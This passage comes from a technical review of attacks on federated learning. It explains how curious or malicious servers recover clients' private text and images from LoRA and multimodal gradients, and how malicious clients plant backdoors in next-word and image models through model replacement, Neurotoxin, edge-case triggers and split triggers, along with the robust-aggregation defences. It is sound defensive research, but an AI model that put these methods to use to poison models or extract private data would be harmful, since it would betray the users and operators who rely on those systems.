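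All these clients fine-tuned the whole model and returned changes to every parameter, including the embedding table and the output layer. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022), which introduced FILM, had already proposed freezing the word embeddings as a defence. This would remove the gradient rows that an attacker uses to identify the tokens and confirm the sentences, though it can worsen a model that clients train from scratch.

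### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

Secure aggregation doesn't hinder this attack. It hides individual updates, but the attacker needs only the shared model, which the server has to send out for training to continue. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) points out that the cryptographic guarantee does not cover what the sum of the updates reveals. Hitaj and colleagues made a similar objection in 2017, noting that the protocol's security model treated the server as the only adversary.

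A server that receives only the sum could run the same loop, and would have no gradient of its own to subtract. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) presents two attacks that let an active server go further and extract information about individual clients' data, however many clients take part.

Secure aggregation can still hide who wrote a sentence. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted the server to learn that at least one user had written a word, but not which user. This protects single words better than whole sentences, whose content may identify the writer. Shrikanth and colleagues used one update covering 128 Enron sentences to recover a street address, telephone numbers and a message about a doctor's visit. Timing can also reveal the source. Melis and colleagues note that if someone's photographs first show up in the updates after a new client joins,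 they probably came from that client. *SRATTA*, by Marchand, Loeb and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers records from the combined models alone and groups them by client.

Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients stopped the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues. In their standard test, recovery fell from 100 sentences to zero at every noise level they tried. Clipping made no difference, probably because it mostly rescales the gradients, and the attacker already estimates their scale. Noise also reduced DAGER's recovery to zero, but TIGER recovered text despite the noise by replacing DAGER's strict test with a measure of distance. A more tolerant version of Shrikanth and colleagues' attack might also work despite noise.

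Formal differential privacy is hard to achieve in small groups. Melis and colleagues tried to train a face classifier with noise that protected each client's whole contribution, but the model did not learn with 30 or fewer participants. Small groups are also the most exposed, because the attack recovers the most when a few clients train together with small batches.

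## Attacks on federated fine-tuning of small model parts

Most of the clients described so far sent back changes to the whole model. That takes a lot of resources for a large pretrained model, so clients now often freeze nearly all of it and train only a small part. Their updates contain far fewer numbers, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, still recovered short texts from them almost perfectly. Their attacker is an active server that alters the pretrained model before clients download it.

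### What a LoRA client sends

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is one of the most widely used ways to fine-tune a small part of a model. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which the client trains. In RoBERTa-base, a language model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, W has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. B is 768 × r and A is r × 768, where r is the rank. At rank 4, the two matrices have 2 × 4 × 768 = 6,144 entries, about 1% as many as W. Typical ranks run from 1 to 64.

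In Sami and colleagues' setup, the model multiplies each token's embedding by B, which reduces it to r numbers, and then by A, which expands those back to 768. The gradient for each column of B is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. The server gets only r such sums from each matrix, so DAGER's span test works only if the batch has no more than r tokens, and at rank 4 almost every sentence is longer than that.

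### One token in each column

In MineGrad, the server chooses both the frozen model and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, and sets them so that a single token dominates each column's sum.

The server first changes the position vectors, which the model adds to the word embeddings. For each position, it sets a different pair of entries to 100 and −100, while the entries of ordinary word embeddings lie between −1 and 1. It also makes every layer except the last pass tokens on unchanged. The last layer averages the tokens, so that the classifier's output depends on all of them.

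B starts at zero, and each row of A contains a single 1. Changing one column of B therefore changes only one entry of each token, the second of the pair that belongs to the target position. A normalisation layer then rescales the token, which shifts the first entry of the pair, the one the classifier uses. The size of the shift is proportional to the product of the two entries. For the target token, the product is about 100 × (−100) = −10,000. In any other token, the same two entries hold ordinary word values, such as 0.4 and 0.2, whose product is 0.08. The column's gradient is therefore almost entirely the target token's embedding multiplied by a known factor. The server divides by that factor, subtracts the position vector and looks up the nearest word.

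The attack also works only if the classifier mislabels the text. The server rigs the classifier to predict one class with near certainty, so a text that belongs to that class produces no gradient. The server must then try again in a later round with a different class.

The rank limits how many tokens the server can recover from each layer. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, and the last one does the averaging, so at rank 4 the server can recover up to 44 tokens from the attention output matrices in the other 11. It can also use the LoRA matrices on the attention layers' value weights. A client gains little by lowering the rank, because the server can use more layers instead. Using several layers at rank 2 gave the same scores as using a single layer at rank 16.

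Longer texts cause a different problem. Each position needs its own pair of entries in every attention head. A head in RoBERTa-base has 64 entries, enough for 32 pairs, so in longer texts the pairs begin to collide. The small contributions of the other tokens also add up, and pretrained word embeddings lie so close together that a small error can lead to the wrong word. When Sami and colleagues lengthened the texts from 16 tokens to 32 but still targeted only the first 16, the share they recovered fell from 100% to 79%. Replacing the word embeddings with more widely spread ones improved recovery on every model.

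### Results on text and images

The main tests used one 16-token text at a time, at rank 4, with 100 texts from each of five datasets, including news articles, restaurant reviews and questions. The table gives the range of average scores across the datasets. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
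| BERT-base | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | 0.73–0.82 | 0.91–0.94 |

The attack also recovered over 99% of tokens from GPT-2. Sami and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so a server that tuned them for BERT-large might recover more tokens from that model.

With several texts in a batch, each column reveals only the average of the word embeddings at one position. The server draws random word embeddings in advance and scores every word in the vocabulary by its dot product with that average. In a batch of M texts, the average score is 1/(3M) for a word that is present and zero for one that is absent. This gap is about ten times the random variation in the scores with eight texts, but only 3.5 times with 64. At 64 texts, about a dozen absent words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would score as high as a present word by chance. The attack recovered 98–100% of tokens from batches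 of eight and 42–52% from batches of 64. These figures count words at each position, and the method does not determine which words belong to the same text.

The same design works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The average LPIPS was 0.20 on 100 images from CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on 100 from CIFAR-100. Sami and colleagues describe the results as close to the originals, but both averages are above the limit of 0.1 that Du and colleagues set. Text is probably recovered more accurately because the server can replace a slightly wrong embedding with that of the nearest word, which removes the error. There is no list of possible patches to match against, so errors in an image remain.

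For that reason, DAGER can't attack images. On 16-token texts from Yahoo Answers, its scores fell sharply once the rank was below 16, while MineGrad still worked at rank 4. DAGER's server doesn't modify the model, so the comparison shows how much an active server gains.

### Defences and detection

Secure aggregation did not stop MineGrad, because the server can send different LoRA matrices to different clients. If a client receives zeros for both A and B, its gradients for them are also zero. The server sends zeros to everyone except its targets, so the sum contains only the targets' gradients. Sami and colleagues read the texts of two clients at once this way, using separate layers for each. They still recovered every token of 16-token texts when 100 clients took part.

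Pruning 99% of the gradient did not weaken the attack, because it mostly removed entries that were already zero and kept the ones that carried the text. The attack also worked despite noise with a standard deviation of up to 1. It failed when clients clipped their gradients to 1, but if clipping only scaled the whole gradient down, the server could probably use the 100 and −100 it planted to work out the original scale. Dropout in the attention layers gave some protection. The server still recovered 92–95% of tokens at a typical dropout rate of 10%, and about 60% at a rate of 40%.

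A client could easily detect the attack by checking the model. The altered model puts every text in the same class, so testing it on a few labelled examples would expose the attack, as would comparing its weights with the published RoBERTa weights. Sami and colleagues argue that phones usually train in the background, for example at night, when nobody is watching the loss, and that the server has the data after one round. A user might therefore miss the attack, but software could run either check before training starts. The comparison is impossible if the server pretrained the model itself and never published it. The test on labelled examples would still work, as long as the code that runs it does not come from the server.

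### A vision transformer that clients would accept

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) criticised MineGrad as easy to detect and described an attack that leaves the model useful. It applies Jeon and colleagues' generator attack to vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA. Training all of ViT-Small exposes about 21 million gradient entries, compared with about 3.5 million for LoRA at rank 128.

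On an ordinary LoRA model, the generator attack often produced the right patches in the wrong places. Self-attention mixes information from all the patches, and a frozen model returns no gradient for its position vectors, so the same patches in a different order can produce nearly the same update. Badiya and colleagues therefore had the server add trainable position vectors to every layer. The scores below are PSNRs in decibels for single images at rank 128.

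| Images | Ordinary LoRA model | With trainable position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| CelebA faces, 128×128 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Stanford Cars, 64×64 | 9.0 | 20.8 |

The change raised the model's accuracy slightly, from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on Stanford Cars, so clients would have little reason to reject it. Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture openly and then follows the protocol. But a server that chooses an architecture because it leaks more is hard to call passive, even if it never inserts malicious weights.

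The results are weaker evidence against LoRA itself. Without the extra position vectors, the attack reached only 15.8 dB on the easiest images, so most of the leakage came from parameters that LoRA does not normally train. The headline scores also depend on unusual starting values. LoRA normally starts with one matrix at zero, which makes the other matrix's first gradient zero. With this standard initialization, the CIFAR-10 scores were 13.5 dB and 23.5 dB.

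The attacker also knew the labels and had a generator trained on similar images. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 still gave 24.2 dB on CIFAR-100, even though the datasets did not match exactly. Larger batches lowered the score more, to 21.0 dB for four CIFAR-10 images and 11.8 dB for 32. When clients trained on 16 images for two to eight local steps, the score was between 13.1 and 13.6 dB.

Noise was a much better defense against the generator search than against MineGrad. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered SSIM from 0.79 to 0.31, and raising it to 0.1 lowered SSIM to 0.03. MineGrad's server only has to find the nearest word, so errors spread over 768 numbers can largely average out, whereas the generator search has to fit the noisy gradient itself.

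### Models that take images and text together

Some models take an image and a text as a single example, which gives an attacker two sources of information about it. In two attacks from 2025, a passive server exploits this. In both, the clients return gradients for the whole model, so the results do not show how much LoRA would help.

*Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models* (Ben Hemo, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that answer questions about scanned documents. The client's example consists of a document, a question and an answer. The attacker has blank copies of common forms, such as invoices or medical forms, so it needs to reconstruct only the filled-in fields.

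Because the question and answer both affect the gradient, the attack recovers them first, building on text attacks such as DAGER. It then adjusts the blank form until the form's gradient matches the client's. A single word may cover less than 1% of the page and barely affect the gradient, so Ben Hemo and colleagues added a penalty based on a filter that detects sharp edges, and other penalties that favour smooth, grey images. On Donut, a model that reads documents directly from their pixels, the attack perfectly reconstructed 70.1% of the words.

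The typed question and answer are more exposed than the document, because an attacker can test them against a vocabulary. The document's words are only patterns of pixels, which the attacker has to search for. But a client who types a harmless question about a medical form can still leak the form, which holds the sensitive information.

In *MMGIA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues studied clients that train separate networks for images and text. The server first reconstructs the image and the text independently. It then passes both through CLIP, a public model that represents images and their captions as similar lists of numbers. The server adjusts each reconstruction towards a weighted average of the two lists, giving more weight to the reconstruction whose gradient matches the client's more closely. For example, match scores of 0.6 for the image and 0.9 for the text give weights of 0.4 and 0.6.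 The server repeats both stages until the two lists are similar enough.

The next table compares, for single examples, the attack with the best attack on each input alone. SSIM is out of 1 and ROUGE-L is out of 100.

| Dataset | Image alone, SSIM | Image with text, SSIM | Text alone, ROUGE-L | Text with image, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.927 | 62.4 | 79.8 |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 0.379 | 0.479 | 44.1 | 51.6 |
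| Flickr photographs and captions | 0.446 | 0.517 | 51.9 | 60.7 |

Combining the two inputs helped with both. SSIM and ROUGE measure different things, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so these scores can't show which input leaked more. For the X-ray reports, ROUGE-1 was 73.9 but ROUGE-2 was only 21.7, so the attacker found most of the words but few of the word pairs. That may be enough to reveal a diagnosis, but the recovered text could also lose a "no" before the diagnosis.

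The CIFAR-100 text result means little. The dataset has no captions, so Zheng and colleagues captioned every picture "A [class] in the image". An attacker who knew this pattern would get four of the five words right and score 80 without using a gradient, even if they guessed every class wrong.

The attack also worked better with a suitable public model. Using a version of CLIP trained on radiology images raised SSIM for the X-rays from 0.479 to 0.652, though SSIM fell to 0.317 for batches of four. Differentially private training with ε = 1 reduced it to 0.214 but cut the model's accuracy from 90% to 53%, while ε = 10 hardly affected the attack.

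### Ten clients tested for leakage and poisoning

Clients can share even less than LoRA matrices by training only a model's last layer. In *Federated Art Chase* (October 2026), Perifanis and Pavlidis tested such a system against both curious servers and malicious clients. It recognises ten kinds of simple drawing, such as circles, stars and doughnuts. They first trained a small image network centrally to 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then trained only its last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters (1.3%).

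For the leakage test, one client took a single training step on five sketches of different classes. A passive server picked the five classes with the most negative entries in the last layer's gradient and got four of the five labels right. A refined rule found all five, but only when one of its settings was in a narrow range, from about 0.0008 to 0.019.

The server did not recover the drawings. For instance, it produced a neat triangle where the client had drawn a single diagonal stroke. The average SSIM was 0.130, and it was 0.055 when Perifanis and Pavlidis compared the reconstructions with sketches of other classes. The average PSNR was 8.7 dB, lower than the 10.4 dB a blank canvas would have scored. The gradients of the reconstructions matched the client's almost perfectly, so Fan and colleagues' explanation for poor reconstructions, that the search fails to match the gradient, does not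 apply here. Many different drawings share nearly the same gradient in this case, so a better search would not help.

Combining clients also hid how many sketches of each class they held. The server's estimates accounted for 87.5% of the labels with one client and 75% with five or ten, while guessing equal numbers of every class would have accounted for 80%. These results may understate the risk, because the server based its estimates on typical sketches, and the private sketches were unusually hard for the model.

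For the poisoning tests, the ten clients trained for 50 rounds under FedAvg. In one attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 20% of their sketches and labelling those as doughnuts. The table gives the attack success rates after the last round. FLTrust is an averaging rule that gives more weight to client updates that resemble one the server computes on its own clean data.

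| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Relabelling | Backdoor | Backdoor with FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Relabelling by three malicious clients did more damage than relabelling by five, because those three happened to hold most of the circles. The share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of attackers. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary sketches by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a server that monitored only accuracy would probably miss it. The backdoor's success rate rose slowly and was still rising after 50 rounds. The rest of the network was frozen, so the last layer could respond to the white pattern only through features the network already computed.

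FLTrust also reduced the success of relabelling by three clients from 12.6% to 0.8%, but it could not help when every client was malicious. These results favour the defence because the attackers only changed their data and did not try to disguise or enlarge their updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once. Their leakage tests assumed one plain gradient step, but the poisoned clients trained for a full pass with Adam, which would have prevented the server from calculating the gradient exactly.

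## Planting a backdoor from one malicious client

The malicious clients that Perifanis and Pavlidis tested changed only their training data, and their backdoor took hold slowly. A client that also changes its update can plant a backdoor in a single round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) on an image classifier and on a model that predicts the next word of a sentence. Researchers have since disagreed about how easily a server can prevent such an attack.

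### Why the server accepts the update

The server can't check the labels in a client's data, and secure aggregation also stops it from detecting an unusual update or identifying its sender. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier.

Even without secure aggregation, a server that rejected odd-looking updates could also reject honest ones, because honest updates differ widely. Learning from those differences is a main reason for training on so many devices. A phone with unusual photographs may return a model that is far from the shared one and has low overall accuracy, and the server is supposed to accept it. The server also can't reliably keep attackers out, since some of the millions of phones may run modified software.

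An attacker who controls a client can also change the client's learning rate and number of training steps, but not how the server combines the updates.

### Model replacement

Suppose m clients hold equal amounts of data, so that FedAvg adds the plain average of their changes, wₖ − wₜ, to the shared parameters wₜ. The attacker trains a model w* that does the normal task well but also contains the backdoor. If the attacker sent the plain change w* − wₜ, averaging would divide it by m. The attacker therefore sends m(w* − wₜ), and the result is

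wₜ₊₁ = w* + (1/m) Σ (wₖ − wₜ), summed over the honest clients only

The factor m cancels the division, so the attacker's model replaces the shared one, apart from a small shift caused by the honest clients.

In a simple example, ten clients train a model with one parameter, which is now 2, and one client is an attacker who wants it to be 5. If the attacker sent a change of 3, averaging would reduce it to 0.3, and honest clients could soon undo that. The attacker sends 30 instead. If the nine honest changes add up to 0.5, the average change is 30.5/10 = 3.05, and the parameter becomes 5.05. Early in training, honest changes are larger and tend to point the same way. If they added up to 9, the parameter would become 5.9, and the backdoor might not work. The attack therefore works best when the model has nearly finished learning and the honest changes mostly cancel out.

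The exact factor also depends on the server's learning rate. Both of the 2018 experiments used a factor of 100. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can increase it from round to round and test whether the backdoor works in the model the server returns. On the word-prediction task, smaller factors still gave high success rates, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

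### Green cars and restaurant suggestions

In the image experiment, 100 clients each held part of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. The trigger was either green paint (30 images in the dataset), a racing stripe (21) or a striped wall behind the car (12). Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these semantic backdoors, because an unmodified photograph can trigger them. No honest client held any of the images with these features. The attacker mixed them with normal images in every batch so that its model still learned the main task.

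In the word-prediction experiment, each of 83,293 Reddit users was a client, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker chose the start of a sentence and the word the model should suggest next, for example "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

One malicious client, taking part in one round, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% on both tasks without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Poisoned data alone had no such effect. Over the next 95 rounds the success rate fell gradually, faster for some backdoors than for others. The striped-wall backdoor faded more slowly than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest clients' images. The backdoor that suggested "Jeep" after the common phrase "like driving" was one of the weaker word backdoors, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds.

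After the attack, the image backdoors weakened at first and then partly recovered, while the word backdoors had no such dip. Word embeddings make up 94% of the word model's parameters, and each client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger phrase is rare, few clients change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

The image success rates come from only three photographs per backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept these photographs out of the attacker's training data and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them.

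An attacker who controls several clients gets more chances to take part in training. On images, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. On text, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight people, gave the backdoor an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, while the model predicts ordinary next words correctly at most 20% of the time. To match the 50% rate by poisoning data, an attacker would need 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

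The attacker can't choose when the server picks its client. A given Reddit user would take part about once in 830 rounds, and might be picked too early for a backdoor to last. In a 10,000-round test, backdoors planted near the start soon faded, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) therefore considers model replacement highly effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that servers keep training models after releasing them, which gives an attacker many chances to attack a model that has nearly finished learning.

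### Limiting the size of updates

Scaling makes the malicious update unusually large, so a server can counter it by limiting the size of updates, without knowing what they contain. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this defense, called clipping, which is also the first step of differentially private training. In the ten-client example, a limit of 3 reduces the attacker's update from 30 to 3, which moves the parameter by 0.3, the same as without scaling. Clipping removes the advantage of scaling, but a malicious client keeps as much influence as an honest client with a large update.

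Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model read sevens written by 30 chosen people as ones. One malicious client took part in every round, knew the server's limit on the length of an update, and trained its model to stay within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 worked only when the server also added a small amount of Gaussian noise, too small to give a useful differential privacy guarantee. The attack also became weaker when the attacker controlled less than 1% of all clients.

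Sun and colleagues assumed that honest clients could also hold correctly labelled sevens in the targeted handwriting, and training on those examples helps to undo the backdoor. They also assumed that the server can enforce the limit on update length. Under secure aggregation the server can't measure individual updates, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that theirs are within the limit. In 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do that.

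Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tested clipping and noise, on word prediction with 1,000 clients per round, and were less optimistic. Their attack still worked when at least 5% of the clients in a round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The attacker can also choose a backdoor that needs a smaller update. Teaching the model "pasta from Astoria is delicious" took an update of length 53. Changing the last word to "amazing", which is far more common, reduced the length to 37, and changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" reduced it to 27.

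A later replication also suggests that the defence depends on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found that a limit of 5 with noise cut the backdoor's success rate from about 88% to 16%. But for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments, a limit of 10 without noise left success rates of 60% to 70%. The two tests used different limits and only one added noise, so the gap is not due to the data alone.

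### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with "edge-case backdoors", which target inputs that honest clients are unlikely to hold. Each targeted input must have a probability of at most p, a small value, under the usual distribution of the data. In their tests, backdoored models labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "trucks", sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as "negative". Few or no honest clients have examples that would correct the wrong label, so the attacker can plant the backdoor slowly, with updates of ordinary size.

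Wang and colleagues compared an attacker who can only change a client's data with one who also controls its training. The attacker who controls training keeps the client's model within a fixed distance of the shared one, so clipping leaves the update unchanged. Attacking once every ten rounds, with carefully chosen distances, this attacker got past all five defences they tried, including clipping and weak noise. The data-only attacker also got past clipping, but had trouble with Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others.

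*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested clipping with weak noise against both kinds of backdoor. The rare-input attacker in these tests also kept its model close to the shared one. The table gives attack success rates.

| Data | Attack | No defence | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (EMNIST) | Model replacement | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Digits (EMNIST) | Rare inputs | 88.4% | 85.0% |
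| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Model replacement | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Rare inputs | 63.7% | 15.8% |

The digit results support both sides of the dispute, since the defence stopped model replacement but had almost no effect on the rare-input backdoor. On photographs, the defence reduced both attacks, but accuracy on ordinary inputs in the rare-input test was 72.1%, compared with 88.2% without a defence.

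Differences in who holds the targeted inputs explain much of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five of their tasks, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples. A backdoor on rare inputs affects few people, but they may all belong to one group. In one test, Wang and colleagues targeted photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume.

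Defences that reject unusual updates can also harm honest clients whose data is unusual. Wang and colleagues gave one honest client 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected the attacker's updates, but it also rejected this client's, and the shared model remained poor at recognising those planes.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, if slightly altered inputs can fool a network, some change to its weights will give it a backdoor. The proof does not show that a client can push the average to those weights. Their second result is that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, though a practical check might still find many real backdoors.

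### Parameters that honest clients seldom change

Even a successful backdoor fades once the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep changing the parameters that hold it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) looks for parameters that honest clients would not change. Most of the change in a training round falls on a small share of the parameters, so the attacker finds the parameters of the shared model that changed most in the previous round and leaves them out of its own update.

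Suppose four parameters changed by 0.9, 0.02, −0.7 and 0.01 in the last round. The attacker sets its own changes to the first and third to zero and trains the backdoor into the second and fourth. If the next rounds resemble the last one, honest clients will barely change those two parameters, so they will barely weaken the backdoor. In practice, the attacker avoids only a small share of the parameters, such as the 1% that changed most, because avoiding too many makes the backdoor hard to learn.

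Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before its success rate falls below 50%. The table shows lifespans for a next-word model trained on Reddit posts. The trigger was a phrase about people of a given skin colour, which the model completed with an insult.

| Test | Attack rounds | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
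| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 150 | 56 | 154 |

The benefit was greatest for the single common word, whose parameters honest clients change often. In all these tests, the server clipped updates to the strictest limit that did not slow normal training. In another test, adding weak noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Parameters that honest clients rarely update usually change little, so noise disturbs them more than the others.

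These results assume a more persistent attacker than the single client in the 2018 attack. One malicious client took part in each of at least 40 attack rounds, usually as one of only ten participants. Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer only if the attacker can plant it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail against a server that adds a lot of noise.

### Splitting the trigger among several clients

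An attacker with several clients can also divide the trigger among them. In 2020, Xie and colleagues gave each of four malicious clients one piece of a pattern and reported that this worked better than giving one client the whole pattern. Many later attacks built on the idea. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026) reviewed 19 studies of such attacks and found that none had compared a split trigger with the same number of clients using the complete one. Four clients send more poisoned updates than one, so the original comparison could not show whether splitting helped.

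Lian and colleagues ran the missing comparison, testing one malicious client with the whole trigger, four that each had the whole trigger, and four that each had one piece. All three cases used the same honest data and the same random selection of clients. In the main tests, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and the attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Including variations, the study had 875 runs on image classifiers.

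Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gains came from tests with 14 malicious clients. Splitting the trigger among the same clients changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

They also recreated the original study's setting, in which clients attack one after another with scaled updates. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more success than one client that attacked once, matching the published advantage. But four clients with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more, and one client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them. Most of the reported benefit therefore came from attacking four times.

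Whether splitting the trigger helps depends on where the pieces are. Xie and colleagues placed theirs close together. The next table shows how many percentage points splitting added to the success rate after 100 honest rounds, compared with the same four clients using the whole trigger.

| Model and images | Pieces close together | Pieces in the four corners |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
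| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| ResNet-18, greyscale CIFAR-10 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| ResNet-18, road signs | −1.3 | +2.6 |

Lian and colleagues added the corner tests after seeing their main results and repeated each setting only five times. Moving the pieces to the corners changed both their position and the distance between them, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

A backdoor trained on pieces of a trigger can work without all of them. The best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the full pattern could therefore miss a piece that still works. This did not happen with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. But after this defense, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time when the pieces were in the corners, compared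 with 35.4% for the whole-trigger backdoor.

The study covers only small patterns added to images, so it provides little evidence about triggers made of words. Lian and colleagues also tested a version of Neurotoxin, which did worse than an ordinary single attacker, but they caution that their version may be weaker than the original.

### Defences that rely on an honest majority

Recent defences try to find malicious updates without rejecting honest clients whose data are unusual. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) has the server pick the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most. The server groups the clients by their updates to those layers and trusts the largest group. A second check can clear some of the other clients. For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five layers of its update with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result less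 weight. The paper describes the second check inconsistently, since honest clients should get high scores but the algorithm clears suspects with low ones.

Abacha and colleagues tested the defence with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The attacks' success rate stayed below 2.1% on four image datasets, whether they used whole triggers, split triggers or Neurotoxin. Without a defence, Neurotoxin's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.5%. Average accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The server wrongly flagged at most 9.1% of honest clients, while FLAME, an earlier defence that also suppressed the backdoors, wrongly flagged about 32%.

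The defence by Hu and colleagues exaggerates the differences between updates, finds a core group of updates that agree closely, and averages only those nearest to that group. It cut the success rate of model replacement to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on EMNIST. For the rare-input attack, the paper's table gives 2.7% and 3.8%, but its text gives 4.7% and 5.8%. Both pairs are far below the 85% that clipping and noise allowed on EMNIST.

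Abacha and colleagues' defence assumes that most clients in the whole federation are honest, while Hu and colleagues' defence assumes that most clients selected in each round are honest. Random selection can break the second condition even when the first holds. Hu and colleagues' server picks 20 of 200 clients per round. If 40 clients were malicious, they would make up at least half of the selected clients in about one round in 700. Over the 500 rounds of their CIFAR-10 training, the chance of at least one such round would be about 50%, and one is enough for model replacement. With 20 malicious clients, such a round would be extremely unlikely. Both defences also compare individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide from the server.

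## Degrading the shared model, and averaging rules that resist it

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy for everyone, unlike a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy almost intact. Researchers disagree about whether anyone would want to poison a model this way. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, doubted it, because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server can detect the drop in accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider it a serious threat to commercial systems. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, so a competitor could sabotage it unnoticed.

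A server can protect itself by replacing the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Such rules stop crude attacks, but attacks that stay within the normal variation between clients can still succeed. In tests, these attacks required control of a much larger share of the clients than anyone is likely to have in a big federation.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, which average 1.05. If a fifth client sends −100, the average drops to −19.16, and the parameter moves far in the wrong direction.

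Model replacement relies on the same weakness. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017) proved that weighting the clients differently does not help if the malicious client has nonzero weight and knows the other updates.

The server could instead pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule rejects −100, but two malicious clients can defeat it together. If one sends −100 and the other sends −19.16, the second update is the average of all six updates. The average minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the server picks −19.16.

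### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter, which is 1.0 in the five-client example. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

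The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −100 and 1.2, and the remaining three average 1.0. This rule also tolerates any malicious share below half, but the server needs an upper bound on the number of malicious clients because it must trim at least that many values from each end.

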